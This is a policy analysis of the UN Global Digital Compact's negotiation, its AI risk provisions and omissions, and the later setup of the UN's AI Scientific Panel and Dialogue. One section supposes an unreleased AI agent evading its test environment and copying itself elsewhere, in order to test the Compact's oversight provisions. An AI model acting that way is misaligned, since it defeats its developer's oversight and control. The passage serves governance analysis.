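Before July, the EU had complained about weaker human rights references, the United States had opposed new UN bodies, and the G77 and China had asked for the return of "enhanced cooperation" in internet governance. Of the three, only the G77 and China clearly got new wording they had asked for. According to DNSRF, "enhanced cooperation" came back in Rev 4. The bloc had asked for it in writing in June and had then broken silence on Rev 3. This is the best-documented case of a delegation changing the text that summer, though the change did not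 concern AI.

### Rev 4 and the objections of August

The co-facilitators circulated Rev 4 under the silence procedure on 27 August, six weeks after the first round failed. The leaked file's name contains that date, but DENIC dates the circulation to 28 August, when the leaked copy became public. Delegations broke silence again before the deadline two days later.

This time, no source names a Western government among the objectors. Surasky lists Syria, Iran, Russia, Venezuela, Nicaragua and India, while DENIC lists India, Eritrea, Iran and Russia. India, Iran and Russia are the best supported because they appear on both lists. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation counts more than ten states that broke silence before the summit but does not separate the two rounds.

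Knowledge of the AI clauses in Rev 4 depends heavily on Surasky, who compared the disputed paragraphs with those of Rev 3. His reading of the internet clauses agrees with DNSRF's, which suggests that his comparison is accurate. He is less reliable on politics. In his article on Rev 3, he described the American-led AI resolution as aligned with China and the Chinese-led one as closer to the United States.

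He lists 22 disputed provisions. Six are in the AI chapter, where the paragraph numbers had moved up by one:

| Paragraph in Rev 4 | Subject | Change from Rev 3, according to Surasky |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Risk-based approach, with all countries and stakeholders taking part | None |
| 55(a) | Assessing AI's future directions and implications | None |
| 55(b) | Compatible governance through shared best practices | None |
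| 56 | The panel and the dialogue | The dialogue no longer "could be informed" by the panel |
| 57 | Talks on terms of reference for both bodies | Minor |
| 63 | Money for AI skills | A firmer request to the Secretary-General, but for "voluntary" financing |

In paragraph 63, the co-facilitators also asked the Secretary-General to take account of his advisory body's proposal for a global AI fund. This partly revived an idea they had removed in Rev 3. The paragraph no longer singled out developing countries.

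Of the provisions on this list, 55(a) is the closest to catastrophic risk, since a government that assesses where AI is heading might conclude that the direction is dangerous. But the objection could equally have been about who would do the assessing. Surasky puts paragraph 50 under the participation of non-state actors, which suggests that the dispute there was over "all stakeholders" rather than "risk-based".

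Surasky's list omits paragraph 3, on unknown risks and human oversight, and paragraph 4, on the non-military limit. It also omits the sentence on assessing AI's impact and the promise of "robust human oversight of AI systems". If the list is complete, these passages had no declared opponents by the end of August.

The requests that he and DENIC describe are about other subjects:

- **National law.** The objectors wanted the Compact to require technology companies to respect the laws of the countries where they operate. Such a clause could support a safety rule for AI models, but it could also support an order to hand over a dissident's messages.
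- **Sanctions.** They wanted it to prohibit "unilateral coercive measures", the UN term that countries under sanctions use for them. Surasky thought this was a tactic to weaken the process. For Syria or Iran, however, sanctions limit access to software and equipment, so the concern may have been genuine.
- **Human rights and shutdowns.** DENIC says that the objectors mainly criticised the references to human rights and the condemnation of internet shutdowns.

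None of these would have changed how the Compact addressed dangerous models, except indirectly. Surasky concluded that the disputes were mostly political and only partly about problems specific to AI.

### The last edits

On 9 September, the co-facilitators sent the President of the General Assembly a text that, in their words, "reflects the additional commitments reached". According to Surasky, they had changed just one paragraph in substance since Rev 4. It was 29(d), on internet shutdowns, which they had shortened twice in two months:

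1. In Rev 3, governments would refrain from shutdowns and ensure that any restriction on access complied with international law, including the principles of "legality, necessity, proportionality and non-discrimination".
2. In Rev 4, the four principles were gone, and restrictions had to accord with international law and with national laws that complied with it.
3. In the September text, governments would simply refrain from shutdowns and from measures that target internet access.

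Surasky thought the dispute over Rev 4 was about the loss of "non-discrimination". DENIC thought the objectors disliked the condemnation of shutdowns itself. DENIC's explanation fits Iran better, because Iran still rejected paragraph 29(d) in October, when only the condemnation remained.

The only other change he found was a correction to the wording on child sexual abuse. With one possible exception, the changes that mattered for AI and human rights were therefore in place by the end of August.

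That exception is the panel's name. In Rev 3, "independent" described the panel but was not part of its title, and the same is true in Surasky's summary of Rev 4. ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity* reproduces the adopted clause, which provides for a "multidisciplinary Independent International Scientific Panel on AI". Either Surasky overlooked a capital letter, or someone moved the word into the title between 6 September and the summit. UN editors may have done it, because the adopted clauses also spell out "artificial intelligence" in places where the drafts had "AI". Both versions call for an independent panel, but later negotiators would find it harder to drop the word from the title.

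Rev 4 dropped the sentence linking the panel to the dialogue. The link was already weak, since Rev 3 said only that the panel's work "could" inform the dialogue. The two bodies could still cooperate without it, but a government that did not want to discuss an alarming report could now say that the Compact did not call for such a discussion.

The co-facilitators narrowed the UN human rights office's advisory service in two stages. Under Rev 3, governments would acknowledge its work "upon request and within existing and voluntary resources", so it could not count on new money from the UN's regular budget. Surasky found no change to that paragraph in Rev 4, but a separate paragraph on follow-up in Rev 4 invites the office and other UN agencies to support the Compact "within their existing mandates". A ministry could still ask the office whether a planned AI system would violate anyone's rights,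 but the office could answer only if it had the staff.

Surasky was pessimistic about the September text. He wrote that the summit "has begun to fail before convening", and he expected last-minute negotiations and perhaps a vote on the Compact.

### The Russian amendment

The vote on 22 September concerned a proposed amendment to the Pact, not the Compact itself. Belarus, North Korea, Iran, Nicaragua, Russia and Syria had submitted the amendment two days earlier, and it was published as the UN General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024). It would have added a two-part paragraph to the Pact. The first part said that governments should drive the UN's decisions and that the UN must not intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any State", a phrase from the UN Charter. The second asked the Secretary-General to check whether UN bodies respected this rule and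 whether the Pact would duplicate existing work.

The amendment did not mention AI, but it could have affected the AI panel and dialogue, because both were new and several governments had already warned that they might duplicate the work of other bodies. At the Assembly's eightieth session, beginning in September 2025, the Secretary-General would have had to propose ways to avoid duplication, perhaps before either body had started work.

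According to the verbatim record of the UN General Assembly's *3rd plenary meeting* (2024), Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Vershinin, complained that delegations had never negotiated the text together, paragraph by paragraph. He wanted the talks to continue and introduced the amendment in case the Assembly went ahead.

The Republic of the Congo, on behalf of the African Group, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. Mexico supported the motion and said that nobody had raised this text during the negotiations. It added that it would have liked amendments of its own but thought the draft was the best result possible. Venezuela, also speaking for Iran and Syria, replied that its side had raised the substance of the amendment and that others had ignored it.

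The motion passed with 143 votes. The six sponsors and Sudan voted against it, and the 15 abstainers included China, Cuba, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. India, which had broken the silence procedure in August, voted for the motion.

The vote also divided the like-minded group, the 16 countries Pakistan spoke for in October. Three of them supported the motion, four opposed it, seven abstained, and Eritrea and Venezuela are not in the roll call. The group's members disliked how the co-facilitators had run the talks, but most were unwilling to reopen the Pact over it. The vote was about procedure, so it is poor evidence of what any of the 165 voting countries thought of the AI chapter.

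The Assembly then adopted the Pact and its annexes without a vote, so Surasky had been too pessimistic. Just before the decision, a UN official told delegations that the cost of the AI panel and dialogue was impossible to estimate until governments had settled how the two bodies would work.

### Statements on AI and human rights

The next day, *Statement by Deputy Foreign Minister of the Russian Federation Sergey Vershinin* dissociated Russia from the consensus on the Pact and the Compact. Vershinin objected to a stronger role for the UN human rights office, which he accused of bias. He also said that the Compact encouraged attempts to give non-governmental bodies the same standing as governments in decisions on technology, and that it created review mechanisms with unclear mandates. He did not mention AI, so he probably meant the arrangements for reviewing the Compact itself. In February,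 Russia had been the firmest opponent of new AI bodies. By September, it either considered the panel harmless or had more pressing complaints.

Other governments explained their positions on 7 October, in the UN General Assembly's *18th plenary meeting* (2024). Argentina dissociated itself from the Pact and both annexes. Its delegate quoted President Javier Milei on "the ideas of freedom" and listed rights such as private property and free trade, but did not identify a fault in the Compact. In a commentary for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, Anda Bologa saw Argentina's decision as a sign of wide unease among developing countries. Argentina's statement is weak support for that view. African governments had just defended the text against Russia. Cuba, a frequent critic of Western positions, wanted the new AI panel set up and concrete proposals for a global AI fund "without delay".

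Iran was more specific and rejected ten provisions of the Compact by number. Five of them, including those on shutdowns and surveillance, had been on Surasky's list of disputes in August. None is in the AI chapter, though two concern digital public goods, which include open AI models. But Iran insisted that any system for governing AI respect national sovereignty and give all UN members an equal role. It objected to outside authority over AI but did not dispute that AI is risky.

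Governments criticized the treatment of human rights for opposing reasons. The United Kingdom wanted stronger language in all three texts, although it welcomed the Compact's mention of the advisory service. Australia said the Compact did not adequately reflect how human rights depend on one another. Venezuela thought the summit's texts promoted human rights at the expense of development. Syria regretted that the Compact did not mention sanctions. The EU asked for human rights and the participation of non-state groups to be part of the design of the AI panel and dialogue.

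The United Kingdom gave the clearest support for the panel as a source of advice on risk. In April, it had wanted evidence and substantive discussion before the UN created such a body, but it now praised the emphasis on sharing information and on "building independent scientific understanding of the opportunities and risks". It still wanted the UN to complement work elsewhere. Switzerland similarly asked that both bodies build on existing forums.

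China wanted the UN to lead and warned against letting "a small circle" monopolise the governance of new technology. The United States said it was proud to have supported the Compact, but Ambassador Lu warned against duplication on AI. He added that the Compact did not mandate a new UN office for AI, an idea his government opposed. In his spoken remarks, he did not repeat the confidential paper's argument that a panel was premature, but he left further clarifications to a written submission.

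Few speakers treated AI as dangerous. Canada said that governments must "keep the risks in mind" while using technology for development. Namibia, which had co-chaired the talks on the Pact, warned of a future that included "the unchecked rise of dangerous technologies that threaten our security and liberties". It did not specify which technologies, and it went on to recommend AI as a tool for better government. South Africa spoke of an "existential threat" to humankind from nuclear weapons, not AI.

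## What the adopted text says about advanced AI risk and what it leaves out

About a dozen provisions of the adopted Compact could apply to the most capable AI models. Most of these provisions state a shared view or a general aim, and none has legal force. The strongest are the commitments to create the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, because governments also told a UN officer to start setting them up.

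### The surviving provisions

The paragraph numbers below come from the United Nations draft that governments approved at the summit.

| Paragraph | Who acts | What they undertake | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, on unknown risks | Governments | Recognise "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known" | No; no action follows from it |
| 3, on oversight | Governments | Recognise the need to identify and reduce risks and to ensure human oversight | No; nobody in particular has to meet the need |
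| 4 | Governments | Pursue the Compact only in the non-military domain | No, but it limits every other provision |
| 8(i) | Governments | Promote a responsible approach to a technology's whole life cycle, "with effective human oversight" | No; a principle for interpreting the commitments |
| 8(m) | Governments | Make their cooperation forward-looking and able to anticipate, assess and monitor new technologies | No; the verb is "must", but no task or deadline follows |
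| 50 | Governments | Recognise the need for a balanced, inclusive and risk-based approach to governing AI | No |
| 51 | Governments | "Urgently need to" assess and address AI's effects on development and on people's wellbeing and rights | No; it names no assessor and no date |
| 55(a) | Governments | Assess where AI is heading and what it implies | Political promise |
| 55(d) | Governments | Promote transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight" of AI | Political promise |
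| 56(a) | Governments together | Establish the Scientific Panel to assess impacts, risks and opportunities | Political promise; needs a further Assembly decision |
| 56(b) | Governments together | Start the Global Dialogue, with companies and others taking part | Political promise; needs a further Assembly decision |
| 57 | President of the General Assembly | Appoint two diplomats by September 2025 to work out the terms for both bodies | A request that UN officers normally carry out |

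No court enforces the Compact, so its verbs are the best guide to how much a government has promised. A government that "recognises" a risk agrees with a statement about it but does not promise to do anything. "We will" and "we commit" are political promises that other governments and campaigners can quote later. In several places governments "call on" companies to act. Companies did not sign the Compact, though paragraph 66 invites them to endorse it.

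Paragraph 64, in ITU's copy of the text, weakens even the promises by saying that governments will carry out the Compact while "respecting national policies and priorities and applicable legal frameworks". A government whose policy is to leave AI developers alone could cite that phrase to claim it is keeping its promises. Governments will not formally compare promises with results until a high-level review in the Assembly's eighty-second session, which begins in September 2027.

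In paragraph 32(b), which is outside the AI chapter, governments call on technology companies and developers to create industry accountability frameworks that include "auditable public reports". The surrounding section is about online abuse, but the wording is not limited to social media. A developer of frontier models could respond by publishing its safety tests in enough detail for an outsider to check them. This is the Compact's nearest equivalent to the outside inspection that advocates requested in 2023, though companies would help write the standards they had to meet.

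### Subjects the Compact omits

The Compact has no provision on six subjects that are central to the debate on advanced AI:

- Frontier models. Governments treat AI systems as a single category, so the text gives no reason to look first at the most capable ones.
- Loss of control. The nearest wording is on human oversight, which governments did not define.
- Biological or cyber misuse. Governments promise to improve their capacity to keep digital networks secure, but do not mention attacks that use AI.
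- Capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which stricter rules begin. A risk-based approach needs lines of some kind, and paragraph 50 leaves each government to draw its own.
- Incident reporting. Paragraph 32(d) calls on social media platforms to let users report policy violations. Nothing similar exists for AI accidents.
- Early warning about AI. The phrase "early warning" appears only in a commitment on data systems for disasters.

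Governments had already accepted some of this content six months earlier in resolution 78/265, where they encouraged one another to test AI systems before use and to let outsiders report incidents. That resolution still stands, and in paragraph 51 of the Compact governments recognise existing efforts to make AI safe, secure and trustworthy, so the omission did not cancel anything. Because the Panel and the Dialogue get their mandates from the Compact, however, diplomats who wanted either body to collect incident reports would have to argue for it from the beginning.

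### A model that aids a biological attack

Suppose a company publishes a general-purpose model that anyone can download. A small group with little training uses it to make and release a pathogen, and thousands of people die. The attackers are not soldiers, so the case probably falls within the non-military domain.

Under paragraphs 51 and 55(a), governments should have been assessing what AI could do, but none was required to test this model. The risk-based approach supports strict measures against a danger this large but does not specify any. The Panel could have studied the problem in general, but it has no right to examine a company's unreleased model and no power to delay a release.

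The Compact's human oversight provisions do little to prevent misuse, because a misused model is still under human control and doing what its users ask. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for suspicious requests and block them, but it cannot see what people do with a downloaded copy.

Other parts of the Compact encourage this kind of release. Governments describe open AI models as digital public goods if they comply with the law and "do no harm". They also commit to developing and spreading "safe and secure" open models by 2030. A model that can help cause an epidemic presumably fails both conditions, but governments did not decide who would judge this. Somebody would have to do so before release, since nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

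The Compact's human rights provisions are more useful for addressing AI-assisted biological attacks. In paragraph 23(b), governments commit to safeguards against "any adverse impact on human rights" that results from people's use of new technology. This wording covers a mass-casualty attack carried out with an AI model, because the attackers are using the technology and the deaths are an adverse impact on the right to life. A government could fulfil this commitment by requiring developers to test for dangerous biological abilities. Under paragraph 25(a), developers are asked to carry out due diligence and impact assessments throughout the life cycle of their technology.

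Governments also call on companies to apply the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a voluntary standard from 2011. Under these principles, a company that cannot address every harm at once should start with the most severe. A developer following this rule would examine the risk of a pandemic before most other problems. The principles can therefore lead developers to consider catastrophic risk, even though the Compact does not name it.

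Remedy is harder to apply to an attack with a pathogen, because the victims would be harmed offline. Paragraph 25(b), which asks companies to provide remedy, concerns human rights "online", and the commitment to protect individuals in 23(b) concerns "the digital space". A lawyer could reply that the Guiding Principles have no such limit and that governments endorse them in both paragraphs 22 and 25(b). Even then, a bereaved family would need a court with authority over a developer that might be in another country, and would have to prove that the attack depended on the model. Compensation would not reverse the harm, but the prospect of paying it might make developers more careful.

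### A system that escapes its developer's control

The oversight provisions fit a different accident much better. Suppose a company is testing an unreleased AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own. The agent gets around the restrictions on its test environment and copies itself to computers elsewhere. The company cannot find all the copies, but nobody has been hurt so far.

This is a failure of "effective human oversight", and principle 8(i) lists testing among the stages that need it. But in paragraph 55(d), governments promise only to "promote" oversight. A government that had published good guidance could say it had kept that promise, even if this developer ignored the guidance. The promise also ends "in compliance with international law", so it gives no government permission to disable copies on another country's servers.

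The larger problem is that the Compact gives nobody the task of deciding, in the hours after the incident, whether the agent is dangerous, or of coordinating a response. It does not require the company to tell its government, or the government to tell anyone else. The Panel could write about the incident if it found out. The Dialogue takes place alongside existing UN conferences, and the next one might be months away.

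Due diligence would help before an AI agent escapes its test environment. Paragraph 25(a) covers the whole life cycle, so it applies to unreleased models, and a careful assessor would ask whether the test environment could contain them. But human rights assessments usually begin with the people whose rights are at stake, such as job applicants or the residents of a particular town. The risk of escape is easy to leave out because an escaped agent might eventually harm anyone or no one.

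The agent's escape itself has no identifiable victim, so there is nothing to remedy until someone suffers. If a copy of the agent later shut down a hospital's computers, the patients would have a complaint that the rights provisions could support. It is also unclear whether an agent acting against its developer's wishes is in "use", the word on which 23(b) depends.

### Catastrophic and existential risk in the Pact and the Declaration

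Governments used much stronger words elsewhere in the same resolution. In the opening of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), heads of state say they face "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make". They do not list these risks, and the only danger they directly call "existential" is nuclear war.

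| Place | What governments wrote | Connection to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pact, opening | "Rising catastrophic and existential risks" | None stated |
| Pact, peace and security chapter | Nuclear war "could pose an existential threat to humanity" | None |
| Pact, Action 23 | A pledge to address terrorists' misuse of new technologies, including digital ones | AI would qualify but is not named |
| Pact, Action 26 | Pledges on biological weapons and biological risks | None stated |
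| Pact, Action 27 | Pledges on autonomous weapons and on assessing the risks of military AI | Direct, but without "catastrophic" or "existential" |
| Pact, global governance chapter | Some global challenges "could overwhelm and threaten all of humanity" | None stated |
| Pact, Action 54 | A request for a better UN response to "complex global shocks" | None stated |
| Declaration, paragraph 19 | A pledge to reduce the risks of existing, new and emerging technologies | AI would qualify but is not named |

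On a generous reading, the opening sentence includes AI, because AI is a risk that people are choosing to create and the Compact is an annex to the Pact. But governments are more specific when they introduce the Pact's chapter on science and technology, where they emphasise the risks that technology could deepen inequality and discrimination, interfere with human rights and slow development. Their main concern about technology was evidently who would benefit from it.

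The Pact is more useful than the Compact for the biological attack. Under Action 26, governments pledge to improve how they "anticipate, prevent, coordinate and prepare for" biological risks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. They also pledge to strengthen measures to stop non-state groups from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, and to develop stronger rules against biological weapons, possibly including binding ones. A government could use these pledges to justify, for example, making companies that sell synthetic DNA check their customers' orders. That would help to stop an attack whether or not the attackers had used AI.

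The Pact is less helpful in the case of the escaped agent. United Nations members define a complex global shock as an event with severe consequences for a significant proportion of countries and the world's population. An escape that alarmed the agent's developer but harmed nobody would not qualify. Even for a disaster, members ask the Secretary-General in Action 54 only to "consider approaches" to a stronger response, within his existing powers.

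The Compact excludes military AI, a gap that Action 27 partly fills. In it, governments agree to keep assessing the risks of military AI throughout a system's life. Civilian and military AI are therefore handled separately, although some general-purpose models fall into both categories.

The words "catastrophic" and "existential" do not appear in the principles, commitments or actions of the Declaration on Future Generations, even though human extinction would prevent future generations from existing. Governments promise in the Declaration to strengthen "anticipatory risk analyses" and invest more in preparing for future global shocks. *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity* (Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo, 2025) proposes connecting the Declaration with the Compact. Together, the two texts would support asking that assessments under paragraph 55(a) consider people not yet born.

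### Objections from human rights groups

Most of the criticism after adoption came from people who thought the rights wording was too weak. The most detailed criticism is ARTICLE 19's *UN: Global Digital Compact must build a truly collaborative digital future*, a joint statement by 22 organisations and two individuals. The signatories welcomed the adoption and the recognition that human rights law applies to digital technology, but they thought that states' obligations were not strong enough and that the text applied them inconsistently. They feared that governments might misread the Compact as lowering existing standards.

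Critics' most important complaint for advanced AI is that governments did not commit to "refrain from or cease" using technologies that are fundamentally incompatible with human rights, although they had called for this in resolution 78/265. This would have been the only commitment in the Compact that could oblige a government to switch a system off. Campaigners are usually concerned with tools such as mass face recognition, but the wording could also have covered a government laboratory's model that nobody could control.

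A civil society advocate interviewed by DW Akademie gave a more favourable account. The advocate said that the principles at the start of the Compact contained most of the human rights language the advocate's group had wanted, which was its "biggest win", but that the text became less clear where governments applied those principles to particular subjects. This is true of the AI chapter, where governments promise in paragraph 52 to reduce AI's risks "in full respect of" human rights law but do not name any practice that the law rules out.

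Other critics focused on enforcement. In *Reactions to the Adoption of the UN Global Digital Compact* (Hendrix, 2024), Barbora Bukovská of ARTICLE 19 warned that the Compact could be less effective because it is non-binding. Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, called the text "weak and vague" and blamed a lack of collaboration between governments. He was also one of the two individuals who signed the joint statement, so his criticism is not independent of it. An interviewee in CIVICUS Lens' *The Global Digital Compact could have been stronger on human rights* could not tell how the UN had used the groups' submissions.

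Jan Rydzak of the World Benchmarking Alliance, which rates companies' conduct, counted ten appeals to technology companies in the Compact. He disliked the request for companies to help design their own accountability frameworks, since the industry has few incentives to regulate itself well. Lauren Compere, an investor, had the same worry. Both still thought the Compact would make it easier to pressure companies, because campaigners and shareholders could now cite a standard that governments had agreed on.

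That is the best reply to the complaint about enforcement, though its strength depends on who owns the AI developer. Investors can press a company whose shares they own, but they have less influence over a privately held developer and almost none over a government laboratory.

Rebecca MacKinnon of the Wikimedia Foundation defended the Compact's vagueness, saying the text had to be broad for every government to accept it and that the details would come when governments, companies and civil society put it into practice. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Unpacking the Global Digital Compact* (2026) also attributes the vague wording to the search for consensus. It contrasts the Compact with the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a binding treaty from 2024. But a treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and a state that finds the duties too demanding can stay out. The Compact has far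 more participants, with much lighter commitments for each.

### The objection about catastrophic risk

People concerned mainly with catastrophic risk can object that the Compact never mentions it. The Panel could devote every report to jobs, bias and energy use and still satisfy paragraph 56(a). An official who wanted to hire specialists in biological misuse could not cite any sentence in the Compact that calls for them.

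There are three good replies to this criticism. First, the Panel can still assess risks that the text doesn't name, because "new risks for humanity" is a very broad phrase and the Panel's mandate excludes only the military domain. Second, a list would have become outdated, because nobody in 2024 could be sure which abilities would be most worrying a few years later. Third, many governments have no frontier developers and face more immediate problems, so they might have refused to sign.

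The first reply shows that the Panel is allowed to study catastrophe, but the objection is that nothing makes it likely to do so. The second reply is a reason to avoid a fixed list of dangers, but governments could have avoided such a list by asking for regular reports on the most capable models, whatever their abilities turned out to be.

The third reply is speculative. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and India had all accepted the word "catastrophic" for frontier AI at Bletchley Park, and every UN member that joined the consensus on the Pact accepted it for risks in general. None of the Compact's known drafts contained the word, so there is no evidence that any government refused it. It seems more likely that the co-facilitators never tried to include it.

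### The case for the Compact

António Guterres called the Compact the "first truly universal agreement" on the international governance of AI, according to the Irish Examiner's *UN General Assembly approves Pact for the Future*. This slightly exaggerates, because the General Assembly had already adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote earlier in 2024, and Russia and Argentina dissociated themselves from the Compact. The agreement to create institutions was new.

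China also welcomed the result. A Chinese spokesman said on 23 September that his country wanted the UN to be the main channel for digital governance, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation. *A New Era in Digital Governance* (Wainaina and Marani, 2024) had called the final version a significant step forward a few days before the summit.

The fullest defence came from Ian Bremmer and Marietje Schaake in a commentary for Project Syndicate. They had been rapporteurs for the Secretary-General's AI advisory body, so they were partly judging their own proposals. They pointed out that 118 countries belonged to none of the existing international arrangements on AI, and argued that only the UN had the legitimacy to bring every government together. For them, the aim at this stage was to agree on the scale of the opportunities and problems, "not to compel governance".

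Their main example was climate change. They wrote that, thanks to the IPCC, people now argue about how to respond to global warming and no longer seriously dispute whether to respond. A similar panel on AI could give governments a shared factual basis. This is a plausible account of what a scientific body can achieve. But while agreement about the facts may be necessary, it has not been sufficient for climate change, since they say in the same article that climate summits have failed to produce enough action.

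Bremmer and Schaake were more optimistic about AI than about climate change because they thought AI involved fewer conflicts of interest. Cutting emissions has short-term costs, whereas everyone could gain from AI that people share safely. They used the word "existential", but only to say that AI should not threaten the survival of existing governments and companies.

The comparison is weakest for frontier models. A developer that delays a release for several months of safety tests may lose customers to one that does not, while people everywhere bear the risk of an accident. A country that pays to cut its emissions while its neighbour continues to pollute faces much the same conflict. If the parallel holds, governments will eventually need enforced rules, and the Compact offers a place to start discussing them.

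Timo Harakka, a Finnish member of parliament who also contributed to Hendrix, called the Panel "urgent and necessary". He hoped it would estimate "real risk probabilities" and restrain excessive optimism and gloom. Harakka had signed the Manhattan Declaration, in which experts led by professors Yoshua Bengio and Alondra Nelson agreed on principles for the Panel just after the Compact's adoption. The Compact does not ask the Panel for probabilities, so the Panel's members would decide whether to estimate them.

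### One scientific assessment or two

By the time governments adopted the Compact, another group of scientists, led by Bengio, was already working on the subjects it omits. The United Kingdom had commissioned their International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI at the Bletchley summit, with the support of 28 countries and the EU. An interim version came out in May 2024, and the full version was due before a summit in France in February 2025. The authors reviewed research on what advanced models can do, how well developers can test them and make them safer, and which dangers they pose, including malicious use.

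In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) considered how this report and the UN's planned panel could share the work. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published the paper on 27 August, the date on the Compact's fourth revision. It draws on a private workshop that Carnegie and the Oxford Martin School held in July. Not all of its 24 authors agreed with every point.

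They praised the British-led report but listed several limits. It covered only general-purpose AI and only risks. Ireland's representative recorded a dissent calling its tone "excessively negative". A few dozen countries took part, most of them rich, and the British government alone had set the rules. The report relied on published sources and could not use companies' confidential data.

The authors argued that no single body could fix all of these problems, because the solutions conflict:

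- Many governments care more about missing AI's benefits than about advanced risks. A report has to cover a wide range of subjects to win their support, but a wide range makes it slower and less focused.
- Governments are more likely to accept findings that they helped to write, but their involvement lets politics in. At the IPCC, where 195 governments have to approve each summary, a full cycle takes five to seven years.
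- Peer review makes a report more reliable, but the newest information about frontier models is often unpublished and in the hands of companies.

They therefore proposed two assessments:

| | UN assessment | Separate assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A broad range of AI's risks and benefits | Risks from advanced AI only |
| Who controls the text | Scientists and governments together | Independent scientists |
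| Timing | A cycle of several years | At least once a year |
| Main advantage | Political acceptance | Speed and technical depth |
| Possible host | The UN | Safety institutes, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) or the International Science Council |

Each possible host for the separate assessment had a drawback. The network of AI safety institutes knew frontier models most closely, but it was new and did not include China. The OECD had long produced yearly technical reports, but its 38 members are mostly wealthy countries. The International Science Council, a worldwide federation of scientific bodies, was the least political of the three, but its funding was the least certain. For confidential data, Pouget and colleagues suggested having trusted intermediaries collect information from companies and remove sensitive details before passing it on.

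The adopted Compact matches only part of this plan. The Panel has the broad subject matter that the authors recommended for the UN. The authors also advised against a purely scientific process at the UN, because they feared it would report too little on serious risks and still fail to win governments' trust. But governments called the Panel "independent" and did not give themselves a role in approving its reports. Paragraph 57 left that choice to later negotiations.

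Under paragraph 56(a) of the Compact, the Panel draws on "existing national, regional and international initiatives and research networks", a description that fits the British-led report. The Panel could therefore use that report's findings on biological misuse or loss of control without repeating the research. The authors wanted a formal agreement between the two bodies but warned the UN against relying on a single outside source, because governments that had no part in it might reject the result.

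The plan also carries a risk that, if the Panel left advanced AI to outside experts, most governments would never discuss it at the UN, the only forum where they all have a seat. The authors partly recognised this. They thought that if the world could support only one assessment, a scientific report led by the UN would probably be the most workable option.

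## How the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue took up AI risk, 2025 to 2026

The Compact promised a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI but left most of their design to later talks. Costa Rica and Spain led those talks from January 2025. They circulated a zero draft in March and four revisions between May and July, according to the timeline in the United Nations' *Panel y Diálogo sobre Inteligencia Artificial*. The General Assembly adopted the result by consensus as resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025.

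### Resolution 79/325

Governments gave the 40-member Panel the job of reviewing research, not conducting it. Its assessments synthesise and analyse "existing research related to the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI", as quoted in *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. The Panel publishes one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and presents it at the Dialogue. Its co-chairs also take questions from the General Assembly up to twice a year.

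These terms limit what the Panel can do about frontier models. Its members still depend on others to share the results of private tests. They can explain the evidence for delaying a model's release but cannot recommend the delay.

As in the Compact, governments did not specify which risks they meant. But they restored the yearly schedule that the Compact's co-facilitators had removed in July 2024, and they let the Panel issue shorter thematic briefs between reports. The briefs partly make up for the loss of the early-warning task in May 2024.

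The Dialogue's mandate leans further towards development. Governments, companies and others meet once a year for up to two days to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and to help close digital divides. The resolution lists seven subjects for the Dialogue, with safe, secure and trustworthy AI first, human rights fifth, and transparency and human oversight sixth.

CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) lists development as one of nine tasks in the May 2025 draft, alongside human rights and safety. By the July draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, development had become the purpose of all the discussions. A delegation could still raise the danger of an AI system evading its developer's controls, but another could fairly ask what this had to do with development.

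The change suited the G77 and China. According to Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), the bloc said in June that it could not support the draft under discussion at the time. It wanted the new bodies to put support for developing countries first and to give member states the leading role. The bloc's influence on the sentence about the Dialogue's purpose is plausible but unproven, because Global Partners Digital does not connect the two.

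Human rights groups had different complaints about the June draft. Global Partners Digital wanted outside groups to have more say in choosing the Panel's members. It also wanted formal links with the UN human rights office and with the UN's reviews of each country's human rights record, but the July draft mentions neither. In May, Costa Rica and Spain had proposed that an independent committee choose the members, with half the committee nominated by governments and half appointed by the Secretary-General. They then dropped the committee, and under the final text the Secretary-General proposes 40 names for the General Assembly to appoint.

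The June draft also limited both bodies to the non-military domain. Global Partners Digital warned that this could exclude many systems with both civilian and military uses. The adopted resolution excludes "artificial intelligence for military purposes", a phrase that refers to a system's use, not the system itself. On that reading, the Panel can study a general-purpose model that an army also uses, as long as it doesn't study the army's use.

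The hardest dispute that CADE describes was over whether the Dialogue should lead to a negotiated text. The proposals became weaker over the summer:

1. In May, the Dialogue's co-chairs would have consulted on a declaration for the General Assembly to adopt.
2. In late June, the draft provided for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious.
3. In July, governments would have negotiated a declaration that companies and others could endorse.
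4. In the adopted text, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas".

A negotiated declaration would have been an obvious place for commitments on frontier models, such as a duty to report serious accidents. CADE does not name the governments on either side. Global Partners Digital had argued against outcomes that only states negotiate, so some opponents wanted stronger governance.

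### The appointment of the Panel

In August 2025, no government called for a vote on creating the Panel. In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed its 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, the Associated Press reported. The American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, a harder position than in 2024, when the United States had called new UN bodies premature. But the United States was still objecting to the UN's authority, not denying that AI is dangerous.

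Two Americans serve on the Scientific Panel anyway, as do two Chinese and two German members. The members come from 37 countries, including Russia, Iran, Israel, Burkina Faso, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, and serve in a personal capacity.

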